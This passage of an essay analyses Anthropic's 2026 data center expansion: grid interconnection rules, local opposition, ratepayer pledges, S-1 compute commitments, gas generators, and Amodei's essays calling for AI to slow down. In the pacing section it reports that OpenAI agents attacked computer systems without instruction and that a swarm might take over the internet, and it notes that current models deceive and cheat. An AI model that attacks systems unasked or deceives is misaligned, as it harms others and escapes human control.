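Sorg and Paullin note in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (2026) that this was less than the administration wanted. Foley points out in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) that the orders did not by themselves change any operator's terms.

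In its filing with FERC, PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from the mid-Atlantic to the Midwest, has proposed to study new power plants and new large users together in a one-year review. Other operators' filings concentrated on flexible demand, users who bring their own generation, or more transparent costs, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. A one-year study would be a large improvement if PJM kept to it, though the upgrades would still have to be built afterward. Miller (2026), writing for an association of corporate energy buyers in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that the combined queue would instead slow grid connections for both power plants and customers.

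In November FERC also approved faster studies for about 125 GW of power plants and storage waiting to connect to the grid run by MISO, the operator for much of the Midwest (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*). In June the industry group Advanced Energy United said grid operators had made significant progress on reform, but it found no evidence that they were processing connection requests any faster (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*).

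### Local control and environmental review

Anthropic treated zoning mainly as a source of delay, but residents also use it to reject projects. Local opposition blocked or stalled at least 48 data center projects worth $156 billion in 2025, according to *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026). The paper cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed building data centers. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, the share of voters who would be comfortable with a new one nearby fell from 69% in 2023 to 35% in 2026.

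SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) describes overcoming this opposition as one of the government's aims in using federal land. Anthropic's answer was to choose sites where construction would do little harm to communities. That works better for remote land than for a site near a town. Residents who can't vote on a project may also take their objections to Congress or their state legislature. By March 2026, legislators in 11 states had introduced bills to ban new data centers temporarily.

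Anthropic proposed bypassing state zoning in the same month that it opposed federal attempts to block state laws on AI safety. These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Anthropic opposed blocking those laws only if the federal government failed to act itself, and because a NEPA review would replace state and local permits on federal land. The protection residents keep would therefore depend on how thorough that review is.

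Anthropic's proposals would instead loosen environmental rules. Besides the exclusions, it suggested that policymakers consider national security exemptions under the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Air Act, and that data centers be allowed to run their backup generators more often outside emergencies. It responded to environmental concerns mainly by recommending sites with clean air and without wetlands or endangered species, and by noting that the most advanced cooling systems no longer rely on water. The site criteria are sensible, but checking whether a site meets them takes careful local study. Half of the opponents in the Gallup poll named the effect on resources as a reason, more than three times as many as named energy costs.

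Federal power over the grid also has legal limits. In October 2026, FERC rejected most of a PJM plan that would have cut power to large users without matching new generation, partly because it intruded on state authority (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Anthropic's version is legally safer because users would volunteer for the cuts in return for a faster connection.

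### Electricity bills and Anthropic's pledge

Data centers can raise other customers' electricity bills because utilities may spread the cost of new lines and substations over everyone, and because extra demand raises the price of power where supply is short. Klaus and MacCarthy cite a projection by the consulting firm ICF that residential rates will rise by 15 to 40% by 2030 unless states change how they divide the costs. Customers could also have to pay for power plants and lines built for data centers that never open. The research firm Sightline Climate estimates that up to half of the large data centers announced for 2026 might not materialize.

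The evidence on past prices is less clear. Willison (2026) quotes a September 2025 Bloomberg analysis that found wholesale power near data centers cost as much as 267% more than five years earlier. That is the most extreme case, and the comparison starts in 2020, when the pandemic had pushed prices down. Wholesale power is also only part of a household's bill. Even so, Klaus and MacCarthy blame sharp rises in PJM's wholesale prices for higher rates across its 13 states.

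In February 2026 Anthropic promised to cover the electricity price increases that its data centers cause. Amodei told NBC News in a statement that the costs of powering the company's models "should fall on Anthropic, not everyday Americans", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic To Cover Costs of Electricity Price Increases From Its Data Centers* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases*, the company will pay for all the grid upgrades its data centers need, through higher monthly charges. It will also work to bring new power generation online to match their demand and, until that is running, will estimate and cover their effect on prices. It is investing in systems that cut the data centers' power use at peak times.

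These commitments apply to data centers that partners develop for Anthropic's own use. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, Anthropic said only that it was "exploring further ways" to address the effect on electricity prices. This is a large gap, because the company rents much of its compute from cloud providers. Anthropic also gave no formula for calculating its effect on prices and named no outside body to check the result. The calculation is difficult because other data centers, the weather and the price of gas also affect electricity prices.

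Some of those providers signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Trump announced on 4 March 2026. The signatories were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. They agreed to supply or buy new generation, to pay for the grid upgrades their data centers need, and to pay for the power built for them whether they use it or not. The last promise protects ratepayers if demand for AI collapses. Anthropic did not sign, and its own pledge includes no similar promise, but it goes further on price effects by promising to cover them while new generation is still under construction.

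Klaus and MacCarthy argue that such pledges need enforcement by the states, which set retail rates. Virginia has partly done this. Its regulator created a separate rate class for users of 25 megawatts or more, who must sign contracts for at least 14 years and pay at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution costs and 60% of their generation costs, even if they use less power than planned. Ohio requires large new users to reimburse the utility for all of its construction costs.

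Howland (2026) reports in *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* that the Department of Energy has pressed PJM to track whether each large project opens, shrinks or gets canceled, so that the customers whose demand requires new power plants can be charged for them.

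## Buying compute while calling for slower AI progress

On 12 November Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion investment in American data centers, starting with sites in Texas and New York. It was developing them with Fluidstack, a British data center company, and expected them to open during 2026. Anthropic promised about 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 in construction, and presented the project as a contribution to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Amodei said in the announcement that AI was getting closer to speeding up scientific discovery. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) described the project as Anthropic's first major build-out undertaken directly instead of through cloud providers such as Amazon and Google. At about $41 billion per gigawatt, the money would pay for a little over 1 GW.

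Anthropic's "investment" in computing capacity consists mostly of lease commitments. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). By the end of June it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies construct the buildings and buy the chips, and they can borrow the money because Anthropic has promised to pay rent.

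### Why Amodei limits what he buys

At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei explained the danger of committing to too much rent. Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. If it orders too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it orders too much, it can't pay. He said the company therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

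Amodei explained the risk of buying too much compute in his February 2026 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and stood at an annual rate of about $10 billion. Building or reserving a data center takes a year or two, so he had to decide right away how much compute to have in 2027. Two more years of tenfold growth would take revenue to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, enough to pay for $1 trillion of compute a year. But if Anthropic ordered that much and revenue came to $800 billion, he told Patel, "no hedge on earth" could save it from bankruptcy. With fivefold annual growth, revenue would be $250 billion, a quarter of the bill. Amodei chose an amount that would support hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, and accepted that he might have to turn customers away.

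Patel thought this caution conflicted with Amodei's forecasts. He argued that if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is one to three years away, a company should want all the compute it can get. Ordinary businesses might be slow to hire the geniuses, he said, but the geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI.

Amodei replied that he was much surer of the technology than of the revenue. He had a hunch that such AI would arrive within a year or two, but the trillions of dollars might follow a year or two later, or conceivably five. He said a company that had bought compute for mid-2027 would go bankrupt if the AI arrived in mid-2028. He also doubted that $1 trillion of compute a year would be worth much more to a company than $300 billion. Patel said it would be if a competitor bought the $1 trillion, and Amodei answered that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

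This is a good reply on financial grounds, because a one-year error is well within the uncertainty Amodei admits to. It fits less well with his argument about national power. Anthropic had told the government that slow permits and scarce electricity were holding back the capacity the country needed. But by Amodei's own account, a prudent company would limit its orders even if permits were instant, because it alone bears the loss from building too much, while the country shares the security benefit.

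### How the bet turned out

Revenue grew faster than in Amodei's optimistic case. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That is an annual rate of $68 billion, compared with the roughly $56 billion that tenfold annual growth from $10 billion in January would have produced by the end of September.

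Amodei had told Patel that Anthropic's orders would not cover growth that fast, and they didn't. In the third quarter the company used $5.0 billion of compute rented on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) calculates from the company's filing that compute took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, compared with a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The loss also reflects a non-cash charge of $2.0 billion for matching donations, without which Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion. Ordering too little compute was expensive, but the company could easily survive it, as Amodei's argument predicts.

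Anthropic did not name the supplier of the short-term compute. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI and its Colossus data centers, earned $5.03 billion from a single unnamed customer in the same quarter. Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic.

Growth had slowed by then. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, after rising by $6.8 billion in the second. Growth of 47% a quarter is less than fivefold growth a year, the rate at which Amodei's hypothetical company goes bankrupt.

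His example assumes a contract with no way out, but Anthropic has negotiated several ways out of its own. Either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in January and March 2027. Under a program called Anthropic Direct, partners secure land, power and buildings early, and Anthropic commits to chips only when it has a clearer idea of how many it needs. Anthropic plans to replace the expensive short-term compute with this capacity as it opens. These terms make it safer to plan for high growth, but SpaceX can also give notice and could take its chips back before the replacements are ready.

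### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company files before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October. Journalists drew very different totals from it and two November amendments because they counted different contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, started from cloud purchases. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, grouped contracts by the year they begin. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counted only what Anthropic must pay three suppliers even if it doesn't use their machines.

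| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to Google ($121.3 billion), Amazon ($110.0 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion) | Sean |
| At least $475 billion | All cloud purchases, including those from SpaceX and the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 or 2027, and $125–150 billion for capacity starting from 2028 to 2031 | Forlini |
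| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus chip leases | Kahn |
| $895.4 billion | Commitments of every kind, in the amendment of 2 November | Cape Fear Advisors |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, in the amendment of 10 November | EconoTimes |

Some of this money was not firmly committed. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic was still negotiating up to $150 billion of the $750 billion when a draft of the S-1 surfaced in October. The November total of $895.4 billion included $213.8 billion that depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing or getting permits, or that one side had the right to cancel. The $213.8 billion apparently leaves out SpaceX, because only $4.3 billion of it falls due by September 2027, and SpaceX charges about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Anthropic can buy up to $120.5 billion of compute from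 SpaceX through 2029, but if it gave notice at the first opportunity, it would owe less than $25 billion of that from October 2026 on.

The payments also stretch over almost two decades. Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the remaining $449 billion is due between 2031 and 2045. Some of the power contracts run for 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases, so Anthropic is betting that it will still need the electricity long after today's chips are obsolete.

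Even the first year's payments are slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company has to keep growing to meet them. But about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and many can cut back or leave at short notice. Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June, a small fraction of what it had promised its suppliers. It has begun to offer discounts to customers who sign for several years with a minimum spend. The suppliers bear some risk too, since Anthropic pays only as they hand over the capacity, as Sean points out. This protects Anthropic if a data center opens late, but not if customers stop buying.

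### Gigawatts and gas

Anthropic's largest contracts are for power as much as for chips. In a 2026 funding statement that the Singaporean state fund GIC also published, the company listed up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon, 5 gigawatts from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and access to SpaceX's two Colossus sites.

The payment schedule gives a rough idea of the timing. Amodei told Patel that a gigawatt of compute costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. At that price, Anthropic's spending comes to:

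| Period | Spending per year | Implied capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | $39 billion | 3–4 GW |
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $71 billion | 5–7 GW |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $117 billion on average | 8–12 GW |

These estimates are probably too high for 2026, when Anthropic paid extra for short-term compute. They are probably too low for later years, because Anthropic will presumably sign more contracts. When Patel supposed that Anthropic might have 10 GW by 2027 or 2028, Amodei would not give a figure but said the numbers in that calculation were too small.

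In November 2026 Anthropic bought 1.7 GW of gas generators for $3.4 billion, although its July 2025 report had said that solar, batteries and geothermal might be the most economical sources for its first large sites. The generators cost $2 billion per gigawatt, about a twentieth of the cost per gigawatt of an AI campus. If a gigawatt of generators lets chips start work even three months sooner, it saves roughly $3 billion of idle compute, which is more than the generators cost, so a company in that position will take whatever power it can get first.

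If the generators ran nonstop, they would emit 6 to 7.5 million tonnes of CO2 a year, at most about a quarter of the 32 million tonnes that the Better Data Center Project estimates for 2028. To reach that total, Anthropic would need roughly 10 GW running around the clock on average American grid power, or 7 to 9 GW on gas alone. Anthropic could have that much capacity by 2028 if its suppliers deliver on time, but judging by the payment schedule, it would be near the top of the range. The 32 million tonnes would equal somewhat less than 1% of current American emissions from energy.

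The investor Esther Dyson asked Amodei about AI's environmental impact at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He had already published one answer in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he expected AI to improve clean energy and the removal of carbon from the air. If he is right, the benefit could far outweigh any one company's emissions. But gas plants bought in 2026 will emit carbon from the day they start and can run for decades, whether or not AI delivers the advances he expects.

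### The two essays on pacing

By the time the S-1 came out, Amodei was calling for AI to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September. The first was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and this recursive self-improvement had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

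Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it studying today's models, which can deceive and cheat in ways that earlier ones couldn't.

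Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He tied the pace to how fast capabilities advance, and he promised that under a coordinated slowdown the United States would keep its lead and its companies would keep their commercial advantage. He also repeated his call for export controls. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei asked Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside China. The request on remote access closes a gap in his earlier argument, since a Chinese company that rents chips abroad does not need to smuggle them home.

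In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November 2026, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He again rejected a pause, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and wanted to pursue safety talks with China while "holding the line on export controls". He also conceded that a company with safety ambitions has more influence when it is ahead, but that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

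This is close to the plan he described to Jordan Schneider early in 2025, in which the United States would build a two-year lead and use some of it to work on safety. The essays propose to start using that lead.

### Whether building and pacing conflict

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Anthropic is winning that competition and was preparing to sell shares as he wrote. Anthropic's contracts strengthen this objection. It signed further agreements with SpaceX as late as October and bought the gas generators in the same month as the second essay. In the S-1, it told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. A company with such large commitments will find it hard to hold back a better model, especially if customers can switch to a rival the next day.

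The charge also has a technical side. Amodei's first reason for pacing is that AI now does AI research. That research runs on the same chips that serve customers, so more chips mean more artificial researchers and more experiments. In the toy model he gave Patel, a company buys its compute first, and demand then determines how much of it goes to customers. If demand is lower than expected, the spare chips go to research. By that logic, a company that overbuilds will speed up its research.

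The reply is that pacing limits how a company uses its compute, not how much it can own. Larsen and Dean (2026) give the most detailed version of this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They would require AI companies to disclose how they divide their compute, have an auditor check the figures, and then move most of the compute used for capabilities research to customers and safety work. In their example, the share for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19% and the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by about a year. Under such a rule, a new data center would mostly serve users, and the extra revenue would help pay for it.

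Anthropic's spending is far from that division. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development, according to Kahn. Even if the larger figure includes the smaller, about three-quarters went to research. When demand exceeded supply in the third quarter, the company rented more chips instead of moving some from research to customers, which would have saved money and slowed its research. Most of that quarter came before the September essay, and Amodei has a fair excuse, since a company that cuts research when its competitors don't will soon have an inferior model and no customers. That is a reason for rules that bind every company, which he asks for. But until those rules exist, most of the computing capacity Anthropic builds will probably keep speeding up AI.

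Competition with China provides a stronger reason to build. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If American companies slowed their research, they would still have the chips to deploy far more AI across the economy and the armed forces, and to speed up again if China caught up. Extra capacity therefore makes a slowdown less risky, but with a ninefold lead, the United States already seems to have much of this protection. That lead will survive a year of slower building, but perhaps not a decision to sell China millions of chips, so the argument supports export controls more clearly than it supports building more data centers in the United States.

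In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a slightly better model leads to military domination, when energy, manufacturing and logistics matter too. He also asks why Amodei expects AI to remain under American control if it is powerful enough to outweigh all of those. That is a serious problem for any plan that depends on winning first. Amodei answers that careful companies can make the risks very small, but this is mostly a statement of confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the same complaint about the opening of Amodei's essay.

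Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that a year or two would be enough, because he expects that learning to control superhuman AI will take many years, much longer than the American lead. He therefore wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible and a deal with China. If he is right, the extra data centers would add too little time to matter, though they might still strengthen the American position in negotiations with China.

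Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has yet worked out what pacing would require, and the effect on Anthropic's building plans depends on the answer. A wait between models would barely affect those plans, but a cap on research compute would change what the new sites are for. A company that had planned to use three-quarters of its chips for research would have to find customers for most of them.
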